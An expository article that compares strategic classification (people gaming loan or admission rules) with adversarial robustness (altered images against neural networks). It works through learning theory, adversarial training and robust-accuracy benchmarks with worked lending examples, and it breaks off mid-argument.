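# Strategic Classification and Adversarial Robustness: What Connects Them and What Keeps Their Theories Apart

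## Background: classifiers, manipulated inputs and learnability

Strategic classification and adversarial robustness are areas of machine learning research that deal with classifiers, rules that sort inputs into categories, and with people who alter an input because they know or can guess how the rule will treat it. These people are attackers in adversarial robustness and usually applicants for a loan or a college place in strategic classification.

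A loan application is a typical case of strategic classification. If a lender's scoring rule favours applicants with more open credit accounts, someone who expects a rejection can raise their score by opening several credit cards before applying. Podimata (2025) uses this example in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* and points out that the extra cards do not improve the applicant's actual creditworthiness.

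The standard example in adversarial robustness is an altered image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classified correctly, and changed the pixel values of each too faintly for a person to notice. AlexNet then classified every altered photograph they displayed as an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term this way, as a natural-looking input that results from a small change to a real input, crafted to make the model give the wrong output.

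In both strategic classification and adversarial robustness, the classifier is fixed first, and then someone changes the input in response. The correct label is assumed to stay the same, but it can change. For example, a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate. Podimata distinguishes such improvement from gaming, which changes only the features. The assumption is safer for images, since a change that nobody can see does not normally alter what the picture shows.

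The attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake, whereas the applicant just wants the loan. If the lender was about to turn away someone who would have repaid, the extra credit cards correct the lender's mistake.

### Learning a classifier from examples

Both fields take their basic concepts from statistical learning theory, which the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains. A classifier is a function h from a set X of possible inputs to a set of labels, here 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Thresholds on a line are about the simplest example. If x is a credit score, a threshold classifier h_a has h_a(x) = 1 when x ≥ a, and 0 otherwise. With a = 620, an applicant at 640 gets the loan and an applicant at 600 does not. The set of all these rules, one for each number a, is a hypothesis class, written H.

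The 0-1 loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. If h_620 accepts an applicant at 640 who later defaults, the loss is 1. The classifier's true error is its average loss over the distribution D from which applicants come, which equals the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair (x, y) of score and true label drawn from D. The lender does not know D. It has only a training sample of m past borrowers drawn independently from D, and it can compute the share of them that a given rule misclassifies.

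Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a member of H with the lowest error on the sample. Suppose borrowers with scores of 520 and 580 defaulted, while those with 640, 700 and 760 repaid. Any threshold above 580 and no higher than 640 fits all five, and ERM may return any of them. If the sample also included a borrower at 660 who defaulted, no threshold would fit all six, and the best ones would misclassify one.

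ERM needs a limit on H. Without one, the lender could choose the rule "accept exactly those scores at which a past borrower repaid", which makes no errors on this sample but is useless for almost every new applicant. Learning theory studies which classes are small enough to rule out this kind of overfitting.

The usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm, for any ε and δ above zero, returns a classifier that has true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ but not on D. This definition covers the realisable setting, in which some member of H has zero true error. The agnostic setting drops that condition and requires only that the classifier's true error exceed that of the best member of H by at most ε. Lending is agnostic in practice, because two people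 with the same score can behave differently.

Thresholds in the realisable setting show where such a guarantee comes from. Let a* be the true cut-off, with one strip of the line just below it and another just above, each holding a share ε of the population. If the sample contains a borrower from each strip, every threshold that fits the sample lies within the strips and errs on at most a share ε of applicants. The chance that none of the m borrowers falls in a given strip is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that at least one strip is empty is at most 2e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 74 borrowers are enough.

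The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, rather than on its size, which is infinite for thresholds. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can label one point either way, but no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Intervals, which accept everything between two numbers, have VC dimension 2, because they can shatter two points, but no interval accepts the outer two of three points and rejects the middle one. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from the sine function that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

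A class H with a large VC dimension is hard to learn because the labels a learner has seen may not help it predict the others. If H shatters a set of 2m points and the learner gets labels for m of them, it learns nothing about the rest, since H contains a rule for every way of labelling them. For any learning algorithm there is then a distribution on which some member of H is perfect, yet the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class is PAC learnable under the 0-1 loss exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, a result Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. When d is finite, ERM learns the class in both the realisable and agnostic settings. The agnostic setting needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. In the realisable setting the ε² becomes ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the permitted error roughly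 doubles the sample instead of quadrupling it.

ERM is a proper learner, meaning it always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output any classifier. If H is the class of thresholds, an improper learner could return an interval, but its error would still have to be within ε of the best threshold's. Under the 0-1 loss, improper learning is never needed to make a class learnable, because ERM succeeds on every class that any algorithm can learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that in some other learning problems, ERM fails and another method works. Manipulated inputs call for losses other than the 0-1 loss on the original input, so the result for the 0-1 loss does not settle whether improper learning is needed there.

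### Where an input can move

The standard theory assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training sample. A lender can make this assumption false just by announcing a score threshold of 620. If applicants can add up to 30 points to their scores, those between 590 and 620 have an incentive to do so.

The reachable set N(x) contains every point to which someone can move the input x, including x itself. For an applicant with a score of 600 who can add at most 30 points, N(600) is the interval from 600 to 630.

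In strategic classification, a cost function usually determines the reachable set. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the labels −1 and 1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. If staying put costs nothing, a person will move from x to y only if the cost c(x, y) is below 2, so N(x) consists of x and every point y that meets this condition. If each extra point on the score costs 0.05, applicants can profitably raise their score by any amount under 40 points. When features are discrete, such as the number of credit cards, some authors represent the permitted changes as a manipulation graph, with an arrow from each point to every point reachable from it in one move.

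Work on adversarial robustness mostly uses a norm ball, the set of all points within a distance r of x. The distance depends on the norm, which measures the length of a change. If one feature changes by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ1 norm of the change is the sum, 7; the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, 5; and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. For an image, the ℓ∞ ball of radius r allows every pixel to change by up to r at once. In one dimension, the three norms are equal and the ball is the interval from x − r to x + r.

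According to Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, these sets do not describe very well what people can really do. Researchers on images adopted norms because keeping the norm small was an easy way to make noise invisible, and the preference for one norm over another seems to him more a matter of convention than of any analysis of threats. Strategic classification has its own conventions. Hardt and colleagues work mainly with separable costs, of the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Their example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in the home, which correlates with success at school. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of fifty books and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing, whereas a norm would assign the same cost to both changes.

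An attacker could use the free downward move, though a parent has no use for it. Suppose the lender's threshold is again 620 and any score can move by up to 30 points either way. An applicant at 600 who would default moves up and gets the loan, and an attacker in control of the same file would make the same move because it produces an error. An applicant at 640 who would repay stays put, but an attacker would lower the score to 610 to cause a wrongful rejection. An applicant at 600 who would repay moves up and is correctly approved, whereas an attacker would leave the file alone because the lender already wrongly rejects the applicant at that score.

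### From spam filters to two subjects

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of adversarial machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could defeat a linear spam filter and leave the message readable. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014 with attacks on neural networks.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word or other feature and flags a message when the total passes a threshold. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, and the spammer earns a fixed gain if the message gets through. The spammer therefore finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.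 Dalvi and colleagues worked out the best filter against such a spammer. In their experiments, it could greatly outperform a filter trained as usual.

This is close to the loan applicant's problem. Only the spammer changes anything, and each change lowers the spammer's payoff. Hardt and colleagues later described the early work, citing Dalvi and colleagues as an example, as zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. That description doesn't quite fit the 2004 model, which gives each player separate payoffs and in which the spammer can lose from a change without the filter gaining.

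Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explicitly dropped the zero-sum assumption. They argued that a fraudster's goal of profiting from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with few false alarms, and that a learner who prepares for the worst case will often be too pessimistic. They used a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits to a model and whoever generates the data sees it before responding. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the version in which both sides move at once, which suits a spammer who cannot find out anything about the filter beforehand. The Stackelberg game better describes a spammer who can send test messages, and researchers in strategic classification later adopted this form.

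Meanwhile, Szegedy and colleagues had drawn attention to images. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example whose changes were barely visible. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while crafted changes with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation left none. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained network. Szegedy and colleagues also mixed altered images back into the training data, an early form of the defence now known as adversarial training. Researchers in this line of work rarely considered an attacker like the spammer, with a product to sell and a budget. They studied whether any point in a small ball around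 an image would produce an error.

Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, treated strategic classification as a separate subject. They kept the Stackelberg game but called the players Jury and Contestant. They objected to zero-sum models because both players can do well at once, as when a good college admits a good student. They also rejected the usual remedy of keeping the classifier secret, since information leaks out and regulations sometimes require openness. Brückner and Scheffer had defined the solution of the game on the training sample. Hardt and colleagues defined it on the whole population, so they had to prove that a classifier learned from a sample also works on new people. This made it possible to study the problem using PAC learning. For their experiments, however, they returned to spam, using fake reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian social network.

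The two literatures have had little contact since. Vorobeychik, who thinks the distinctions between them are often superficial, cites a 2021 paper by Levanon and Rosenfeld on training classifiers to withstand strategic users. The paper does not mention adversarial training, which was by then the main defence in adversarial robustness research.

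## Strategic classification: people who change their features to be accepted

In the game that Hardt and colleagues defined, each side moves once, and most later work on strategic classification keeps these rules. The learner first trains a classifier h on unmanipulated past cases and publishes it. A person with features x and true label y reads h and then presents features x′, which may equal x. The learner sees only x′ and returns h(x′).

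In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) write γ for the benefit of being accepted. A person with features x chooses the best response, which is the x′ that maximises γ·h(x′) − c(x, x′), the benefit minus the cost of the change. A person does not move if h already accepts them or if every accepted point costs more than γ to reach. Everyone else moves to the lowest-cost accepted point. The strategic loss compares h(x′) with y, the label that the person had before moving.

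The conference tutorial *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024) lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard model. They include the assumptions that everyone faces the same costs, that everyone knows these costs, and that people choose optimally and independently of one another.

### Why the learner moves first

Suppose that applicants who start with a credit score of 600 or more will repay a loan and all others will default. Getting the loan is worth 1 and each extra point on the score costs 0.02, so applicants are willing to add up to 50 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above gets a loan, and those who started between 550 and 599 default. If it publishes 650, only applicants who start at 600 or above get a loan, so the lender approves exactly the people who will repay. The same rule would look poor on the lender's old, unmanipulated records, because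 it rejects every good borrower between 600 and 649.

The lender can do this only because it commits first, like the leader in a Stackelberg game, and can anticipate how applicants will respond to its cut-off. If lender and applicants chose at the same time, the lender could only pick the best rule for the files it expected to receive, and several cut-offs would be stable. For example, if the cut-off is 630 and applicants are spread evenly over the scores, everyone between 580 and 629 moves up to 630. Three fifths of them will repay, and since the lender cannot tell them apart, it does better to accept them all than to reject them all. The same reasoning makes any cut-off from 625 to 650 stable. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove more generally that the stable cut-offs, or Nash equilibria, form an interval whose upper end is the Stackelberg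 cut-off.

The rule that the lender publishes and the rule that it ends up applying are therefore different. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, call the second one the effective classifier. It accepts x if h accepts some point in the reachable set N(x):

ĥ(x) = max { h(x′) : x′ in N(x) }.

The effective classifier of the 650 cut-off is the 600 cut-off. Since N(x) always contains x, ĥ accepts everyone h accepts and possibly others. Manipulation in this model can therefore add acceptances but never rejections. The strategic loss of h is the ordinary 0-1 loss of ĥ on people's original features.

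### Separable costs and the threshold rule

A threshold is an obvious rule to try when there is only one feature. Hardt and colleagues showed that it is also the best rule for many features, whatever the true labels are, if the cost of changing x to x′ is separable, meaning that it has the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. In the school example, c₁ and c₂ are both the price of the books in a home.

A person at x gets in if some accepted point x′ has c₂(x′) − c₁(x) below γ. Whether such a point exists depends only on s, the lowest value of c₂ among accepted points, so the people who get in are exactly those with c₁(x) > s − γ. The learner can therefore replace h with the rule "accept x′ when c₂(x′) is at least s". The lowest accepted value is still s, so the effective classifier is the same. For example, a school might devise an elaborate formula for the books, musical instruments and paintings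 in a home, but parents would look for the cheapest set of these items that satisfies it, so the school could admit the same children by announcing a minimum total price. The learner finds s by trying the values at which some decision on the sample changes.

This works even when the true labelling is computationally hard to learn, but it guarantees only that the learner comes close to the best result any published classifier could achieve against people who best-respond. If the price of a home's contents has little to do with success at school, even the optimal threshold on price may hardly improve on admitting everyone.

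Separable costs can also be unrealistically low for some changes. In the linear case, the cost of a move is the total price of the new features minus the total price of the old ones, or zero if that is negative. A family can then sell a piano to pay for books at no net cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost without such refunds, in which raising feature j costs αⱼ per unit and lowering it is free but earns nothing. Its rules accept people when a weighted sum of their features, with no negative weights, reaches b. A person who moves raises only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, wⱼ/αⱼ, and stops exactly at b. Because acceptance is worth γ, a person will raise the weighted sum by at most γ·maxⱼ(wⱼ/αⱼ). If the lender raises b by this amount, it makes the same decisions that the original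 rule would have made on people's original features. With one feature of weight 1, a unit cost of 0.02 and a benefit of 1, the lender raises its threshold by 50 points, from 600 to 650.

There is no such shortcut for costs in general. Hardt and colleagues show that any cost function on a finite set of points is the minimum of several separable ones. They extend their algorithm to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions. They also prove that when the cost is a metric, meaning it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, even a learner that knows everyone's true label cannot efficiently compute a close approximation to the best achievable accuracy, unless P = NP.

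### Who pays for the higher cut-off

With the cut-off at 650, the lender makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants below 650 have to raise their scores to get a loan. Someone at 610 has to add 40 points, at a cost of 0.8, for a loan they would have received without any change if nobody gamed the score. Applicants below 600 don't try, because reaching 650 would cost them more than the loan is worth. Under the 600 cut-off, the future defaulters between 550 and 599 raised their scores to get loans, while creditworthy applicants didn't have to.

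Milli and colleagues measure this with the social burden, the average cost that people with a positive label would have to incur to be accepted:

B(h) = E[ min { c(x, x′) : h(x′) = 1 } | y = 1 ].

If creditworthy applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800, a quarter of them fall short of 650, by 25 points on average. The burden is 6.25 points per creditworthy applicant, or 0.125. A cut-off of 620 would reduce it to 1 point, or 0.02, but would let in defaulters from 570 upwards. The definition counts the cost of reaching acceptance whether or not the person makes the change. Milli and colleagues chose it partly because they regard optimal responses as a strong assumption in practice.

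The main theorem of Milli and colleagues covers costs under which moving to features that predict a worse outcome is free and moving to features that predict a better one is costly. Under such costs, any rule that is more accurate after manipulation than the cut-off that would be most accurate if everyone were honest also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg cut-off is the most accurate and has the highest burden of all the cut-offs worth considering, since raising it further would add to the burden without improving accuracy. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a cut-off between these two. For instance, an aid organisation after a disaster must avoid wasting supplies on people who game its criteria, but the people it most wants to reach are also those who would find it hardest to change their features.

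The burden can also differ between groups. Suppose the creditworthy members of two groups have the same features, but every change costs one group κ times as much. The difference in burden is then κ − 1 times the burden on the lower-cost group, so it grows as the cut-off rises. In the lender's case, members of a group with a cost of 0.04 per point will raise their scores by at most 25 points. With a cut-off of 650, the lender would turn away all of that group's creditworthy members who score between 600 and 624.

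Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off widened the gap in burden even when raising a score by one point cost both groups the same. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers had to assume the cost of raising a score and tried a range of values, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

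Rosenfeld objects that the trade-off between accuracy and burden depends on the theorem's monotone costs. Those costs reduce every classifier to a single cut-off, so there is only one way to gain accuracy. With richer features and other costs, many classifiers may be about equally accurate but differ in the burden they impose. Rosenfeld reports that adding a penalty for social burden to the training objective could halve the burden with no loss of accuracy. The theorem still holds, but a lender with many features to choose from should not assume that it faces the same trade-off.

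### Rules that leave nobody a reason to move

A lender might prefer a rule under which applicants submit their true features. A classifier h is incentive compatible if h(x) ≥ h(x′) whenever someone at x can move to x′, so that no move turns a rejection into an acceptance. Zhang and Conitzer argue that this is fairer because vulnerable people often do not know that they could gain by manipulating their features, or how to do it.

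In economics, the revelation principle often makes such rules available at no loss. If everyone can report anything, the designer can replace any mechanism with one that produces the same outcomes and makes honesty optimal. To do this, the designer works out what each person would have reported and builds the result into the rule. This doesn't work for the lender. If it published its effective classifier, with a cut-off of 600 instead of 650, applicants at 560 would move up to 600, so the rule would still reward people for changing their features.

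Two allowed moves in a row may add up to one that is not allowed. Suppose there are three positions on a line, 560, 605 and 650, and applicants can move at most 50 in either direction. Someone at 560 can reach 605, and someone at 605 can reach 650, but someone at 560 cannot reach 650 because it is 90 away. Half the applicants start at 560 and will default, the other half start at 605 and will repay, and nobody starts at 650.

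A rule that accepts only 650 classifies everyone correctly, since the applicants at 605 move to 650 and those at 560 cannot. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts 605 must also accept 560, so it misclassifies at least half of all applicants. Ordinary ERM does no better, because it selects a rule that accepts 605 and rejects 560, which fits the past data perfectly, and then everyone at 560 moves to 605 and is accepted.

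Any norm ball has this defect. The triangle inequality ensures that a direct move costs no more than two steps to the same point, but two steps that each fit the budget can exceed it when combined. The separable cost in the lender's example has the same problem, so the limited budget causes it, not the choice of norm.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that transitivity is exactly the condition needed. Misreporting is transitive if, whenever people at x₁ can move to x₂ and people at x₂ can move to x₃, people at x₁ can also move directly to x₃. Suppose misreporting is transitive, people at x₁ can move to x₂, and the effective classifier accepts x₂. Then h accepts some x₃ within reach of x₂. By transitivity, x₃ is also within reach of x₁, so the effective classifier accepts x₁ too, and nobody at x₁ gains by posing as x₂. If transitivity fails for three points x₁, x₂ and x₃, the rule that accepts only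 x₃ has an effective classifier that accepts x₂ and rejects x₁, which gives people at x₁ a reason to move to x₂.

The result appeared earlier in mechanism design. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) credits it to a 2016 paper by Kephart and Conitzer and adds that finding an optimal mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with only two outcomes.

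Transitivity does hold in some realistic cases. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies people who can leave out information but not invent it. An applicant who could omit one test score and then another could have omitted both at once. Zhang and Conitzer describe bank customers who can hide part of their savings but cannot show money they do not have. If a bank accepts only customers with low savings, anyone with more can qualify by hiding money, so every rule amounts to a minimum balance.

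When transitivity fails, requiring incentive compatibility can rule out every useful classifier. Lechner and Urner consider whole numbers from which people can move one step up or down. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts any number must also accept its neighbours, and therefore every other number, so the only such rules accept everyone or no one. In the lender's example, where scores move only upwards, the lender could also accept everyone below some score and reject everyone above it, but it doesn't want that. Lechner and Urner prefer to discourage manipulation without ruling it out, using a loss that also penalizes the classifier for rejecting someone who could move to an accepted point.

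### Gaming and improvement

The models so far assume that people raise their scores without changing their true labels. Podimata describes work that divides features into causal ones, such as hours of study, which change the true label when a person changes them, and proxies, such as owning unread books, which do not. When a person changes a causal feature, it no longer makes sense to evaluate the learner against the old label.

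Shrivastava and colleagues score the classifier against each person's outcome after the change. In their model, a person who moves from x to x′ acquires the same chance of a good outcome as the people already at x′. For a single feature, they prove that the best cut-off lies between the one for honest applicants and the one for pure gaming, which are 600 and 650 here. In the lender's simplified example, where everyone at 600 or above repays, every cut-off in that range is free of errors. With a cut-off of 600, applicants who start at 550 or above become creditworthy by raising their scores to 600. With a cut-off of 650, the lender approves only people who were already creditworthy, and those below 650 have to raise their scores to get a loan. A lender that looked only at its error rate would have no reason to prefer either cut-off.

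Shrivastava and colleagues see it as an advantage that they don't have to specify in advance which features are causal. However, they must assume that the link between features and outcomes in past data still holds when people change their features on purpose. This assumption is plausible for coursework but false for unread books. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) instead uses a manipulation graph with separate edges for improvement and gaming, which someone has to label. It looks for classifiers that accept as many qualified people as possible while keeping false acceptances low. Rosenfeld notes that the causal version of strategic classification is as hard as causal inference itself, and that changing features can also make a person's outcome worse.

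The case against strict cut-offs also changes when people can improve. Milli and colleagues assumed pure gaming but accept that the burden on qualified people may be tolerable if a rule leads unqualified people to improve. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) reports that when features influence the outcome, people may even be better off with an institution that anticipates their responses than with one that ignores those responses.

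### When places are limited

The lender in these examples has a loan for everyone who reaches the cut-off. Colleges and employers usually do not. Vorobeychik points out that people are unlikely to spend much on getting into a college that admits everyone above a fixed bar, so the cases that best motivate strategic classification are competitive ones. If there are k places and the learner gives them to the k highest scores, person i receives

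uᵢ = 1[ i ranks among the top k ] − c(δᵢ),

where δᵢ is the change that person i makes and the bracket is worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rank depends on everyone else's changes, so the applicants are now in a game with one another as well as with the learner.

When two applicants compete for one place, there may be no stable pair of fixed choices. Suppose Ann has a score of 610 and Ben 640, with the same costs as before and whole-number scores. If neither moves, Ben wins. Ann would then do better to raise her score to 641, Ben to answer with 642, and so on until Ann reaches the most she can afford. She then does best to drop out and save her money. Ben has now overspent and should return to 640, which gives Ann a reason to move again. Ann's best response depends on Ben's choice as well as on her own features and the published rule, so no effective classifier assigns her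 a label from x alone.

The same dependence affects people who do not manipulate. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) shows that even small changes in the applicant pool can reverse the outcome for someone whose own application is the same, and that this may be worse for programmes that aim for a diverse or balanced intake. Advice on what to change to be accepted, known as algorithmic recourse, may also stop working once many people follow it. In a model with limited places, *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) finds that competition can sort people into lasting strata and limit how far those at the bottom can rise.

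Ordinary models of adversarial examples have no counterpart to competition for limited places. An attacker who alters one image to fool a classifier does not make the next one harder to alter, and the defender can consider each image and its norm ball separately. Vorobeychik counts scarcity and incentive compatibility among the few topics in strategic classification that make little sense in a purely adversarial setting. Yet researchers in strategic classification have done little work on scarcity. Rosenfeld observes that all the field's common examples, from loans to college admissions, involve a limited number of places, and that learning to rank applicants who compete for them has proved very hard.

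## Adversarial robustness: adversarial training and its learning theory

An attacker who wants an error does not care which error it is. Research on adversarial robustness therefore judges a classifier by whether any allowed change would make it err. The robust loss of a classifier h on an input x with true label y is

ℓ(h; x, y) = max { 1[h(z) ≠ y] : z in N(x) },

which is 1 if h errs at any point of the reachable set and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of this loss over the population, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs with no loss. Since N(x) contains x, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

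In the earlier example, a lender has a cut-off of 620 and an attacker can move any score by up to 30 points either way. The robust loss is 1 for everyone who starts between 590 and 649, including those the lender would misclassify without an attack. Raising the cut-off works against applicants who only want a loan, but here it would just move the vulnerable band, so the lender wants a cut-off with few applicants near it.

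### The min-max objective and adversarial training

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which needs a smooth loss. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so researchers replace it with a loss L that falls gradually as the network becomes more confident in the right label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use the standard objective. If θ stands for the network's parameters and r for the largest allowed change to any pixel, the learner seeks

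min over θ of E[ max { L(θ; x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r } ].

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the inner maximum, and the learner's problem, which is the outer minimum. For each batch of training images, the algorithm holds the network fixed and searches for the changes to the images that raise the loss most. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on them.

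The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than r from its original value, PGD projects it back to the limit. It then repeats these steps from the new image.

For example, suppose a classifier accepts when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, and the input (1, 1), which has a score of 1, is labeled "accept". The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.4, and PGD changes each feature by 0.25 per step. The first step leads to (0.75, 1.25), with a score of 0.25. The second leads to (0.5, 1.5), which changes each feature by more than 0.4, so the projection moves it back to (0.6, 1.4). The score there is −0.2, so the classifier rejects.

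No allowed change could have lowered the score further. For any linear classifier, the worst change in an ℓ∞ ball of radius r lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A deep network has no such formula because its gradient varies from point to point, and PGD can stop at a change that is bad but not the worst.

Robust ERM would choose the network with the fewest training images on which at least one allowed change causes an error. Adversarial training only approximates this, because it minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, searches only part of each ball, and updates parameters in a way that may not converge or reach the best network. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, accordingly treats it as a heuristic for robust ERM.

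The incomplete search also makes robustness hard to measure, because an attack that finds no error does not prove that there is none. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), training on examples from one attack can produce a network that overfits to that attack. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that first seemed to work. Researchers therefore test networks with stronger attacks than they use in training. For example, the robust image classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three PGD steps per image but tested with a 100-step attack and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Another attack might still succeed, so published robust accuracies are upper bounds on the true values.

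### Robust accuracy and what it costs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

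| Images and allowed change | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps, classifies 75.28 per cent of images correctly under attack and 93.6 per cent when they are unaltered. Robust accuracy has improved greatly since 2018, when the best published figure was 47 per cent, in a test with PGD alone. But an attacker can still make the best model misclassify about a quarter of the images, whereas the best ordinary models misclassify 0.5 per cent of unaltered ones.

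How much clean accuracy robust models lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. Against the best ordinary model of any kind, the average loss is 12 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 30 on CIFAR-100. Part of that gap comes from better architectures or additional training data, so the figures in the table are a fairer estimate of the loss from adversarial training itself. They are still rough, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models. On CIFAR-100, the loss falls from 17.5 to 14 points when only exact matches are counted. Only two of the 184 models with a match had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterpart, each by 0.4 points. Developers of defences largely accept the loss, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as a common trade-off.

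The lender's problem shows how the trade-off can arise even when the learner knows the whole population. Suppose everyone who scores 620 or above repays and everyone below defaults. A fifth of all applicants score between 590 and 619, 5 per cent between 620 and 649, and 1 per cent between 650 and 679. A cut-off of 620 makes no mistakes on unaltered scores, but the attacker can cause an error for the 25 per cent of applicants who score between 590 and 649. A cut-off of 650 wrongly rejects the 5 per cent who start between 620 and 649, and the attacker can also push the 1 per cent just above them below the cut-off, so its robust error is 6 per cent. Minimising the robust loss therefore lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points. An image classifier may similarly have to ignore faint patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse.

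*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in two simple models of the data, more training examples can widen rather than narrow the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models. The gap may eventually start to shrink as the training set grows, or it may never shrink.

Adversarially trained networks can also generalise poorly. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified almost every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack. On new images, its robust accuracy fell by about 50 points to the 47 per cent mentioned above, although its clean accuracy was about 87 per cent. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, robust accuracy reached about 90 per cent, with little difference between training and test images.

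If adversarial training continues past a certain point, robust performance on new images can get worse even as the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The optimisation method could be at fault, or fitting the training sample robustly could be the wrong goal. Learning theory can examine the second possibility by assuming that the learner solves robust ERM exactly.

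### When robust ERM fails

Robust PAC learning differs from ordinary PAC learning only in its loss. The learner receives m unaltered examples and knows the reachable sets. In the realisable setting, some rule in H has zero robust error.

Ordinary ERM works because, with enough examples, the training error is close to the true error for every rule in H at once. Robust training error need not be close to true robust error in this way, even for a very simple class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove this with a construction that works for any sample size. For a sample of 100, take 300 inputs whose reachable sets do not overlap. Each rule in the class is vulnerable at 100 of these inputs because it rejects one point in the reachable set of each. It accepts everything else, including all 300 inputs. The class contains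 a rule for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two rules reject the same point.

The VC dimension of this class is at most 1. To shatter two points, a class needs one rule that rejects both and another that rejects only the first, but in this class at most one rule rejects any given point.

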